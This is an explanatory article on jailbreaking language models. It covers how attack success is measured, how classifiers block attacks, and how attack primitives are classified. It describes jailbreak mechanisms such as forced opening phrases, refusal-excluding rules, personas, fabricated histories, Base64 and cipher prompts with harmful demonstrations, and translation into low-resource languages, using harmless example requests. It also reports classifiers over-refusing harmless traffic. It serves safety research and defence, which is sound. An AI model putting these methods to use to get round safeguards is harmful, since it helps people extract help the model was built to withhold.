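# Jailbreak primitives, their combinations, and testing defences on held-out attacks

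## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or built it to refuse. Chat assistants built on language models will answer questions on almost any subject, but developers want them to refuse a few, such as making chemical weapons or breaking into a company's network. Users began sharing ways around the refusals on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Attackers build most of these jailbreaks from reusable techniques called primitives.

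### Refusal inside the model and around it

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text (pretraining), then fine-tunes it to follow instructions. Refusal training, also called safety training, comes next. Typically, human raters or another model compare candidate answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. If the developer omits refusal training, the result is a helpful-only model, which safety researchers use as a baseline for how much harmful detail there is to extract.

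Companies that host their own models usually add classifiers outside the model as a second layer of defence, to screen its traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the pair that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to guard against questions about weapons of mass destruction. The input classifier scores a prompt for harmfulness. The output classifier scores, after each token of the reply, how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples that Anthropic generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

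An output classifier that sees only the reply can miss disguised harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers told the model to answer in innocent substitute words, which made the reply look harmless without the prompt. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. In paid red teaming (people attacking the system on the developer's behalf), 2 serious attacks got past the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of classifiers. That is about half the rate, though two events are too few to estimate the ratio reliably, and the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

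### Base requests and universal jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, the base request, that the model has been trained to refuse. In the paper's mildest example, P asks what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. P′ might be the same question in an encoding, or with extra instructions wrapped around it. If the model misreads P′ and explains something else, the attacker has avoided a refusal but still has no answer to P. Wei and colleagues labelled such outcomes "unclear".

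Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because harmful projects have many steps and a single answer is seldom much use to somebody pursuing one. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific information. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, likewise distinguishes a repeatable method from a single toxic output.

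Sharma and colleagues roughly estimate the difference with a toy model. A process has N steps, all of which must succeed. A novice completes each step with probability 0.95 if the model answers as fully as a helpful-only model would, 0.5 if it gives half the detail, and 0.05 otherwise. A ten-step process then has about a 60% chance of success (0.95¹⁰) with a helpful-only model, but about a 3% chance (0.95⁹ × 0.05) with a jailbreak that yields full answers for nine steps and nothing for the tenth.

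For their own defended system, Sharma and colleagues assumed, from their best red teamer's record, that a novice would get full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. That gives a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 chance of success per step. Over fifty steps, this modest per-step reduction makes the novice about 36,000 times less likely to succeed than with a helpful-only model, which the paper reports as a reduction of five orders of magnitude. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. Sharma and colleagues concede that real novices can notice a failed step and ask again, so the calculation overstates the protection.

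Organisations differ on how many questions a jailbreak must get answered to count as universal. In Anthropic's bug bounty, red teamers had to get the model to answer all ten questions, each with at least half the detail of a helpful-only reply. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of base requests in at least one of five domains. An attack that got answers to eight questions in ten would meet only the second definition.

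It also matters whether a single strategy worked on every question. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a week-long public demonstration in which 339 people tried to extract answers to eight chemical-weapons questions. Four got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had used a universal jailbreak, and called another borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of an answer and rework the attack for several questions.

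The label "universal" has since become politically important. In June 2026, after a jailbreak prompted a US government response, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against its Claude Mythos model. It called this one "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). Outsiders cannot check such a claim without a stated threshold for what counts as universal.

### Attack success rate

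The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For n base requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the attack obtained a response graded harmful for request i, and 0 if it did not. Imagine a model trained to refuse every question about baking. A tester takes ten baking questions, applies one attack to each, and gets usable recipes for four. The ASR is 4/10, or 40%.

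Despite its name, the measure counts requests and not attacks, a point that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) press in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester above could send each question five times and count it as lost if any of the five replies contains a recipe. Perhaps seven questions now fall, and the ASR is 70% with the same attack on the same model. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

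$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ninety tries is about 60%.

Some published comparisons allow one attack more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% with 392 responses allowed per request, while a method that optimises a suffix scored 31% with one. They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. They sent each request fifty times, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was graded a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier survey had scored 88% on that model, with a similar number of tries and a different grader.

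Some of that 83% is due to the choice of requests. The list included questions such as how to use adult dating apps, which no sensible policy forbids, and in the earlier survey the same model answered 31% of the list when first asked. A base request should count only if the model refuses it without a jailbreak. The grading method affects the result at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same translation attacks at 96.0% when they searched the replies for refusal phrases and at 2.7% when a language model graded the replies against written criteria.

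The highest ASR a set of prompts can reach is often well below 100%, and running the prompts on a helpful-only model measures it. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from their bug bounty and got harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because the red teamers had changed their questions so much from the originals. Refusal training lowered the figure to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. In another test, with later classifiers and a narrower focus on chemical weapons, they first discarded every prompt that failed against a helpful-only model. With refusal training alone, 86% of the remaining attacks succeeded, and the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. In both tests, the classifiers provided most of the protection. The 14% and the 86% cannot be compared, though, because most of the prompts in the first test failed even against a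 helpful-only model, and the second test excluded such prompts.

### The cost on harmless traffic

A filter that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. So an ASR needs a second number beside it, the false-positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

A stricter classifier threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more requests from ordinary users. To measure how many requests are wrongly refused, developers often report the refusal rate on a sample of real traffic, reasonably assuming that nearly all of it is harmless.

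Nobody found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's first system in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red teaming, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, too much for it to be deployed. The later classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 successor flagged 0.05% of live traffic while running in the background. The improvement is real, but its exact size is uncertain because the 0.38-point figure measures added refusals and the 0.05% figure measures flagged traffic.

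An average over all traffic can hide a high error rate for a few users. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. The 0.38-point figure therefore understates how often a working chemist's questions would have been wrongly flagged. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, and they attributed the mistakes to the classifiers' limited ability.

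### Two explanations of why refusal fails

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for jailbreaks, and most later work starts from them.

The first is *competing objectives*. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. One of their attacks asks the model to begin its reply with a fixed, eager phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model complies. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the text the model learned from, so it goes on to answer. Another attack sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

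The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to handle some kinds of text in which it was never trained to refuse requests. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 learned enough Base64 in pretraining to follow encoded instructions, but its safety training probably contained few or no Base64 requests.

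To test the explanations, they built attacks based on each one and ran them on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming. They labelled the replies by hand. The figures are the share of requests that got an on-topic answer from two leading models of spring 2023.

| Attack in Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (request sent as it stands) | 3% | 0% |
| Set opening phrase | 22% | 0% |
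| Same, with a neutral greeting as the phrase | 6% | 0% |
| Rules excluding refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Largest combination of simple attacks | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The paired rows are the best evidence for competing objectives. When the researchers kept the form of the prompt and changed only the words meant to make the attack succeed, the attacks on GPT-4 lost most or all of their effect. For mismatched generalisation, the useful comparison is with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only 3% of the Base64 requests because it mostly could not read them. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 made it vulnerable to these requests. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but the combinations still worked on it, so blocking one family of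 attacks had done little to stop the others.

All of this evidence comes from the models' behaviour. Wei and colleagues could not see either model's training data and claimed only indirect confirmation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and considers the reasons for failure poorly understood. The explanations are not mutually exclusive, since the strongest attacks in the table draw on both. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) continues work on the second by testing whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined, on the theory that the combination is further from anything in safety training.

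Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not fix either failure. The training objective trades off safety against staying close to the pretrained model, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to miss. They concluded that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it guards, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. Anthropic later built its classifiers from Claude models, which fits that advice.

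The percentages in the table are out of date. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran up to 1,500 fixed attacks against current flagship models and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,000 attacks they assembled at random included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 500 attacks assembled by an experienced red teamer included 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test attackers who revise a prompt based on the model's replies, so the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hold only for fixed attacks.

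## What counts as a jailbreak primitive

Timm and colleagues built their 1,500 fixed attacks from 67 primitives. Anyone who assembles such a set has to decide what counts as one primitive. For example, if Base64 and a letter-shifting cipher count as two, a second letter-shifting cipher may or may not count as a third. This decision affects every later claim about how many attacks a defence has been tested against. Two published definitions are precise enough to build software on, and they divide the same techniques differently.

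### Primitives as functions on text

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, describe a small programming language, h4rm3l, for writing down jailbreaks. A primitive in this language is a function that takes a string of text and returns another string. It usually has parameters that adjust what it does. An attack p applies one or more primitives in order and turns a base request P into the text P′ that the model receives:

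$$P' = p(P) = f_k(\dots f_2(f_1(P;\theta_1);\theta_2)\dots;\theta_k)$$

Each f is a primitive, and each θ holds that primitive's parameters. Suppose P is "How do I bake sourdough bread?" A translation primitive with its language parameter set to Zulu returns the question in Zulu. A style primitive can then add an instruction to answer in the style of an encyclopaedia article.

None of these functions refers to a particular request. Doumbouya and colleagues therefore distinguish a jailbreak prompt, a finished text about one subject, from a jailbreak attack, which can produce such a text for any subject. An ASR applies only to an attack, because it is an average over many base requests. A prompt copied from a forum often includes a question, which a tester has to separate from the rest before measuring anything.

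A primitive can be any computation. Some primitives in h4rm3l delete characters at random, with a stored seed so that the tester can reproduce the result. Others call a second language model to translate the request or rephrase it persuasively. The main list has 33 primitives, and two of them are general enough to replace all the rest. One adds any text before and after the request, and the other runs any Python code on it. The researchers rewrote all their example attacks using only these two, so the definition doesn't determine how many primitives there are. The specific primitives are still useful, because an automatic search for attacks did much worse with only the two general ones.

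The language can express any black-box attack that consists of one text message. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Because the language represents an attack as a function that returns a single string, it cannot describe a second message sent after the model has replied, or a request drawn as a picture. Doumbouya and colleagues' claim that it can express every black-box attack is therefore too broad.

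### Primitives sorted by role

Timm and colleagues define a primitive more loosely, as one of the distinct techniques that make up a jailbreak. But they sort primitives precisely, into four roles based on what each contributes to the attack.

| Role | Number | What it does | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the base request and can run as an attack alone | An invented cookbook with a gap where the sourdough method belongs |
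| Supporting primitive | 21 | Strengthens an attack without carrying the request | A persona, such as a retired baker |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text and keeps its meaning | The sourdough question in Base64, or as a picture of text |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first reply | A request for more detail |

A supporting primitive is sometimes called an "augmentation", a term that elsewhere in machine learning means altering training examples. Supporting primitives include personas, invented earlier exchanges in which the assistant complied, instructions not to refuse, and appeals to false authority. A transformation may exploit mismatched generalisation or get the request past a filter outside the model.

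The two definitions differ on simple attacks. In h4rm3l, a request encoded in Base64 is a complete attack by itself, and Wei and colleagues tested it as one. Timm and colleagues build every variant around a core strategy, so they test encodings only in combination with one. Personas differ in the same way. h4rm3l has persona templates that surround the request and run alone, while in the FAR.AI scheme a persona supports another technique. A technique's role therefore depends on how a tester uses it and can differ between test suites.

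Timm and colleagues also record where in the model's input a primitive acts. They divide the input into five layers:

- the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the model trusts more than a user's text;
- the message history, meaning earlier turns by the user and the assistant, which an attacker can fabricate;
- the user prompt, where the base request usually enters;
- tools, meaning the definitions of tools the model can call and the results they return, which models sometimes treat as more authoritative than the user;
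- follow-ups, sent after the reply to the user prompt.

A filter that reads only the user prompt will miss an attack placed in another layer. In their July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues delivered each variant as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. Their scores are therefore not direct evidence about attacks through the system prompt, a fabricated message history or tool results.

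### From primitive to variant

A composite is two or more primitives in a stated arrangement. For example, a tester might combine the cookbook with a gap, the retired baker, and a primitive that lays the text out as structured data. To run this composite, the tester must choose a data format and fix the exact wording of everything else. One version each in JSON, YAML and XML gives three variants of the composite. The tester then inserts each base request into a variant and sends the result to the model, so ASR is measured for each variant.

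Timm and colleagues allow one core strategy per variant, any set of supporting primitives, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. They stop at one transformation because models often cannot parse a prompt that has gone through several. If every combination under these rules worked, the number would be

$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7 \approx 6.1\ \text{billion}$$

since each of the 21 supporting primitives is either in or out, and "none" is an extra option for the transformation and the follow-up. Some primitives do not fit together, and the researchers put the number of valid combinations in the hundreds of millions. The 1,500 attacks they ran are at most about 0.0015% of those.

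Under the formula, splitting one supporting primitive into two doubles the number of combinations, even if the two differ only in wording.

### Why testers collect mechanisms and rewrite the prompts

Timm and colleagues drew their primitives from research papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. Instead of copying a published prompt, they usually took the idea behind it, wrote a new version that works with any base request, and tested that.

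Their reason is that developers patch prompts that circulate widely. A model may refuse a famous prompt because it has learned to recognise the wording, but still comply when a new prompt uses the same trick. Testing only on famous prompts would then make a defence look stronger than it is.

Once a tester rewrites a prompt, its published success rate no longer applies. If the new version fails, the tester cannot tell whether the model resists the mechanism or the rewrite was poor. Timm and colleagues also expect verbatim prompts to be weak, but they don't report measuring this. Their expectation is reasonable for flagship models, whose developers watch the same forums, but less certain for models from smaller developers.

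### Hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to Base64. Other attacks are harder to place.

A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places, and a shift of three uses the same function with a different parameter, so the two are variants of one primitive under both definitions. They may still score very differently if the model's training data contains far more text in one of them, so it is sensible to count the cipher once and score each shift separately. Published lists sometimes count variants as separate primitives. The h4rm3l list, for example, has a primitive that inserts words from any chosen list into the request at regular intervals, and separate primitives that do the same with colour names and with military words.

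**A persona written in another language** combines a supporting primitive with a transformation, and the order matters. Adding the persona before translating puts the whole prompt in Zulu, while translating first leaves an English persona followed by a Zulu question. Many taxonomies have no place for such a combination because they assign each attack to one category. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, files an attack that fits several categories under its "dominant mechanism", but a tester can only learn which part dominates by running the parts separately. *JailBound* (2026) has a category for attacks that combine tactics, but it doesn't record which tactics each attack combines. Listing the primitives in order records what the attack contains without requiring the tester to decide which part dominates.

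**A primitive in h4rm3l need not have a nameable technique.** GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 method, adds a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly changes them, using the target model's gradients, to make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting suffix often looks like gibberish, and nobody can say what technique it uses. It is still a primitive in h4rm3l because appending a fixed string is a function on text. The h4rm3l version has a parameter for the model on which the suffix was optimised.

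*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 932 papers on attacks against language models, classifies the GCG search as a method for generating attacks and the suffix it produces as a separate attack that works by obfuscation. This separation prevents double counting, but it does not make the suffix useful as a mechanism. A tester can copy the string or run the search again, but the suffix contains no idea that the tester could express in different words.

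**A conversation that escalates over several turns** is classified here by who writes the turns and when. If the tester writes the whole conversation in advance, including the assistant's side, it is a supporting primitive in the message history. If the tester prepares a few messages and lets the model answer each one, those messages are follow-ups. If the tester reads each reply before writing the next message, the attack is a procedure for producing text, with no finished text to put in an inventory. *JailBound* groups requests split across turns with requests split across encodings, since in both the harmful meaning appears only when the pieces are combined. That grouping helps explain why a filter misses them, but a tester building the attacks needs to distinguish the two.

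### Static and adaptive attacks

The escalating conversation crosses the line between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is fixed before the target answers. Its text m depends only on the base request P and perhaps on some randomness r:

$$m = p(P, r)$$

An adaptive attack uses what comes back. Each new message depends on the earlier messages and on the target's replies y:

$$m_{t+1} = A(P, m_1, y_1, \dots, m_t, y_t)$$

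Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive methods "dynamic", also include searches that read the target's internal values, as GCG does.

An attack written by a language model is adaptive only if it depends on the target's answers. Suppose a tester asks a model once to rewrite the sourdough question as a letter from a worried grandmother. This attack is static because the rewriting model is never given the target's answer, so the letter would be the same for any target. PAIR, a method that *JailMeter* (2026) includes in its collection of attacks, is adaptive because one model holds several rounds of dialogue with the target and uses the target's answers to improve each new prompt.

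Taxonomies that sort attacks by tool can hide this difference. The "LLM-based" class in *SoK* includes attacks that use a model to paraphrase a prompt and attacks that use a model to refine one repeatedly. A defence could stop every paraphrasing attack but few of the refinement attacks, and a single score for the class would not show this.

Follow-ups are less obviously static, because the tester sends them after the target has replied. Timm and colleagues count them as static because their text is always the same. One asks the model to state its own hesitation and then refute it. The model's second answer will depend on its first, but the attacker doesn't have to read either.

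An attack created through an adaptive search can also be static when somebody else uses it. The h4rm3l search program was adaptive because it tried candidates on a target model and used the better ones as examples for the next round. The attacks it saved are fixed functions, so a tester who later runs them on a different model is running a static test. Using a GCG suffix copied from a paper is also a static test. A dataset of such attacks contains the results of searches against older models, so it doesn't measure what a new search against the current model would find.

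A static test also makes some use of the target's answers. Timm and colleagues first tried every variant on a small sample of requests and dropped those that did badly. An attacker who works through a fixed list and keeps what succeeds also learns from the target, but uses its answers only to choose among existing texts. An adaptive attacker uses the answers to change the text.

Timm and colleagues started with static attacks mainly because adaptive ones need a separate search for each base request. That is practical for a handful of requests, but they judged that it would take too many resources for hundreds of requests and many variants. Static attacks also make models easier to compare, because they test every model on the same texts. However, they tend to stop improving against the best-defended models, where adaptive attacks can still make progress. A low static ASR is therefore weak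 evidence that a model would resist a patient attacker.

### Why the counts differ, and what that does to coverage

Published inventories range from a few items to more than a thousand. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by main mechanism, such as persuasion or encoding. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) extracted 912 strategies from WildJailbreak, a large public collection of jailbreak prompts.

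| What the source counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Families of techniques | 7 | *Guarding the Guardrails* |
| Primitives written as code | 33 | Doumbouya and colleagues |
| Primitives sorted by role | 67 | Timm and colleagues |
| Finest categories for jailbreaking | 316 | Iyer and colleagues |
| Strategies from one collection of prompts | 912 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Distinct jailbreaking attacks in the literature | 1,350 | Iyer and colleagues |

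Between these extremes, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the techniques in 32 attack papers to a dictionary of about 400 skills, a figure reported by the summary site Papernotes.

Most of the variation in the counts comes from what is counted as one primitive. One h4rm3l primitive, left out of the 33, contains 78 published prompt templates. It counts as one item if the choice of template is a parameter, and as 78 if each template is a technique. Neither count is wrong, but a reader can't tell from the number alone which rule was used.

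Papers also use different names for the same attack. Iyer and colleagues used a language model to extract attacks from their 932 papers and got 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks of all kinds, including the 1,350 jailbreaks. GCG alone appeared under 29 names. Conversely, 60 of their 507 finest categories each contain ten or more different techniques, and one category for altered images contains 126. Another 106 categories contain no attack from the papers, because the researchers added them for threats they thought possible.

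Finer categories are also harder to apply consistently. Iyer and colleagues had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks. The two models agreed on 94.5% of them when choosing among four kinds of target, such as bypassing safety training or hijacking tools, but on only 80.5% when they also had to choose among six kinds of technique.

The same benchmark can appear to cover jailbreak techniques broadly or hardly at all, depending on how finely the techniques are categorized. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, runs 18 attack methods. In the scheme of Iyer and colleagues, these methods reach four of the six kinds of technique for bypassing safety training, two of them only partly, which looks like coverage of about two-thirds. The same part of the scheme has 377 categories at its finest level, and 18 methods can fill at most 18 of them, or about 5%. The two-thirds figure leaves out untested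 techniques within each kind, while the 5% figure counts as gaps many attacks that may be close copies of those already tested.

A large inventory can also be narrow. Hossain and colleagues applied their 912 strategies to 125 base requests, producing 114,000 prompts. They used only single messages in natural language, so none of the prompts tests a follow-up or a tool result. The 67 primitives in the FAR.AI inventory include six follow-ups and several kinds of media. The shorter list is more informative for a defender who wants to know which parts of a system have gone untested.

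Timm and colleagues offer a partial remedy for near-duplicates, which they use when estimating what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. They measure the overlap between two variants as the number of primitives the two share, divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any primitive common to every candidate. They then calculate an effective number of distinct successes. If n variants are equally likely to succeed and every pair has the same overlap ρ, their formula reduces to

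$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten successful variants count as ten if they have no overlap, but as about 1.2 if they have an overlap of 0.8, because they are then nearly the same attack.

The correction still depends on the list of primitives. For example, two variants might have the same core strategy and persona but use different letter shifts, one of three and the other of thirteen. If the shift is a parameter, the variants contain identical primitives, so their overlap is 1 and they count as one success. If each shift is a separate primitive, the variants share two of four primitives, so their overlap is 0.5 and they count as 1.33 successes.

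## Ciphers, encodings and translation

Transformations such as Base64, a letter shift or translation into Zulu exploit mismatched generalisation and can also get a request past an outside filter. The target model must still be capable enough to work out the request, and some models have resisted these attacks only because they could not read them.

### One question in five forms

| Form | What a text filter receives | What it takes to reverse |
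|---|---|---|
| Plain English | How do I bake bread? | Nothing |
| Base64 | SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8= | A public rule |
| Caesar cipher | Krz gr L ednh euhdg? | A rule and a key (shift of 3) |
| Look-alike letters | Hоw dо I bаkе brеаd? | A table of matching characters |
| Swahili | Ninaokaje mkate? | Knowledge of Swahili |

A filter that searches for the word "bread" matches only the first row, but a capable model can usually recover the question from any row.

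Base64 is an encoding. It follows a fixed rule with no key, so a short program can undo it exactly. The same is true of Morse code and ASCII, which turns "How" into 72 111 119.

The Caesar cipher has only 25 useful keys, so a filter can try them all. A cipher that replaces each letter with an arbitrary other letter has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, which is too many to try. The target can't try them all either, so the attacker usually has to put the key in the prompt, where a sufficiently capable filter could also find it.

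The look-alike row uses the Cyrillic letters о, а and е, which look like Latin letters but have different character codes. Attackers can also put invisible zero-width characters between the letters of a word. A filter can undo both tricks by converting every character to a standard form and deleting the invisible ones.

A short program cannot reverse a translation, so the filter needs a translation system or a classifier trained on the language. Another difference from the other forms is that millions of people write to chatbots in Swahili because they speak it, while very few have an innocent reason to chat in a Caesar cipher.

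### What the target has to do

The target must decode the request and comply with it. In some attacks it must also encode its answer, so that an output filter cannot read the reply. Roughly,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{decodes}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{decodes}) \times P(\text{answer usable} \mid \text{complies})$$

Only the middle factor measures safety training, but a low value for any of the three produces a low ASR. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls a low ASR that comes from misunderstanding "robustness-by-failure". It tested models that accept both text and images, and found that attacks succeeded less often in several low-resource languages (those with little training text). The models rarely refused in those languages either, so they had mostly failed to understand the request. Improving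 such a model's Swahili could therefore make it less safe, even if nothing else changed.

Small models fail on ciphers in the same way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports no ROT13 results because none of its open models could decode it. It also leaves Llama 3.1 8B out of its Base64 test because that model could not decode Base64.

Real encryption is harder still. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery* (2026) tested, without a jailbreak, whether models could find security-relevant details hidden in source code. Most found them all when the code had misleading names and tangled structure. Once the code was encrypted, they failed completely, whether the cipher was weak or strong, even with the key embedded in the code. A model that can run programs could decrypt the encrypted text with a few lines of code, so a developer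 who adds a code tool may remove an unintended protection.

### The CipherChat study

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called CipherChat. Each prompt gave the model the role of a cipher expert, explained the cipher, and showed three enciphered exchanges in which an assistant had given a harmful answer. The request followed in the same cipher, and the model had to reply in it too. A simple program then decoded the reply.

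The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, on 199 requests in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the replies. The researchers first checked by hand whether each model could converse in the cipher, counting a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. The table gives the English results for requests about crime.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: valid | GPT-4: unsafe |
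|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain English with harmful examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher (no actual cipher) | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

A dash means the model produced too few valid replies in that cipher to score. GPT-3.5 Turbo looks safe against Morse code and the Caesar cipher only because it could not use them. With ASCII codes, which both models could read to some extent, the share of unsafe replies across all 11 categories averaged 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for GPT-4.

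In a smaller test in the paper, Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts and unsafe replies to none. It could evidently read the codes and still decline, so the attack needs a model that can read the cipher, but that ability doesn't guarantee success. This result is a counterexample to the suggestion in the paper's title that a smarter model is less safe.

CipherChat is also a composite, and ablation tests measured what each part contributed. For GPT-4, harmful examples in plain English produced 1.0% unsafe replies, and ASCII codes with harmless examples produced 2.0%. ASCII codes with harmful examples produced 68.3%, so almost all of the effect came from the combination. The Caesar cipher and Morse code depended less on harmful examples and still produced 25.6% and 39.7% with harmless ones.

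The strangest result is for SelfCipher, where the prompt, the examples and the request were all in ordinary English and the model was merely told that the conversation was in cipher. When the researchers replaced the mention of a cipher with "English", the share of unsafe responses fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. They suggest that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own. Their other, simpler explanation seems sufficient. Safety training took place in natural language, so an instruction to leave natural language moves the model away from the situations in which it learned to refuse. A decoder doesn't help against SelfCipher because there is nothing to decode, but an ordinary text filter can scan all of the text.

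### Translation by attackers and by ordinary speakers

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 without any special prompt, and translated the replies back into English. People then labelled each reply as harmful, refused or unclear. These are six of the languages they tested.

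| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The study's best-known figure is higher, at 79%. It is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages, so it allows the attacker four tries per request. The best single language, Zulu, succeeded on 53%.

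The unclear replies matter as much as the harmful ones. Hmong's ASR was about half of Zulu's, but GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong requests. Excluding unclear replies, 86% of the Hmong replies were harmful, against 76% for Zulu. Hmong's ASR was lower because GPT-4 was worse at Hmong than at Zulu, and its safety training had not carried over well to either language.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two scenarios by the user's intent. In the unintentional scenario, a Bengali speaker, for example, asks a dangerous question in Bengali without trying to attack the model, which may give a harmful answer that it would have withheld in English. In the intentional scenario, an attacker combines a translated request with a jailbreak prompt found online.

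Native speakers translated 315 English requests into nine languages for the study. In the unintentional scenario, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the English requests. ChatGPT's rate averaged 10.2% across the nine other languages and 14.9% across the three with the least data. GPT-4's averages were 6.0% and 10.2%.

Adding the English jailbreak prompt raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate to 72.1% for English requests and 80.9% for requests in other languages. GPT-4's rose to 28.3% and 40.7%. Most of the deliberate attacker's success therefore came from the prompt, while translating the request added about 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4. Translating the jailbreak prompt as well lowered ChatGPT's rate to 58.7%, probably because the model no longer fully understood the instructions.

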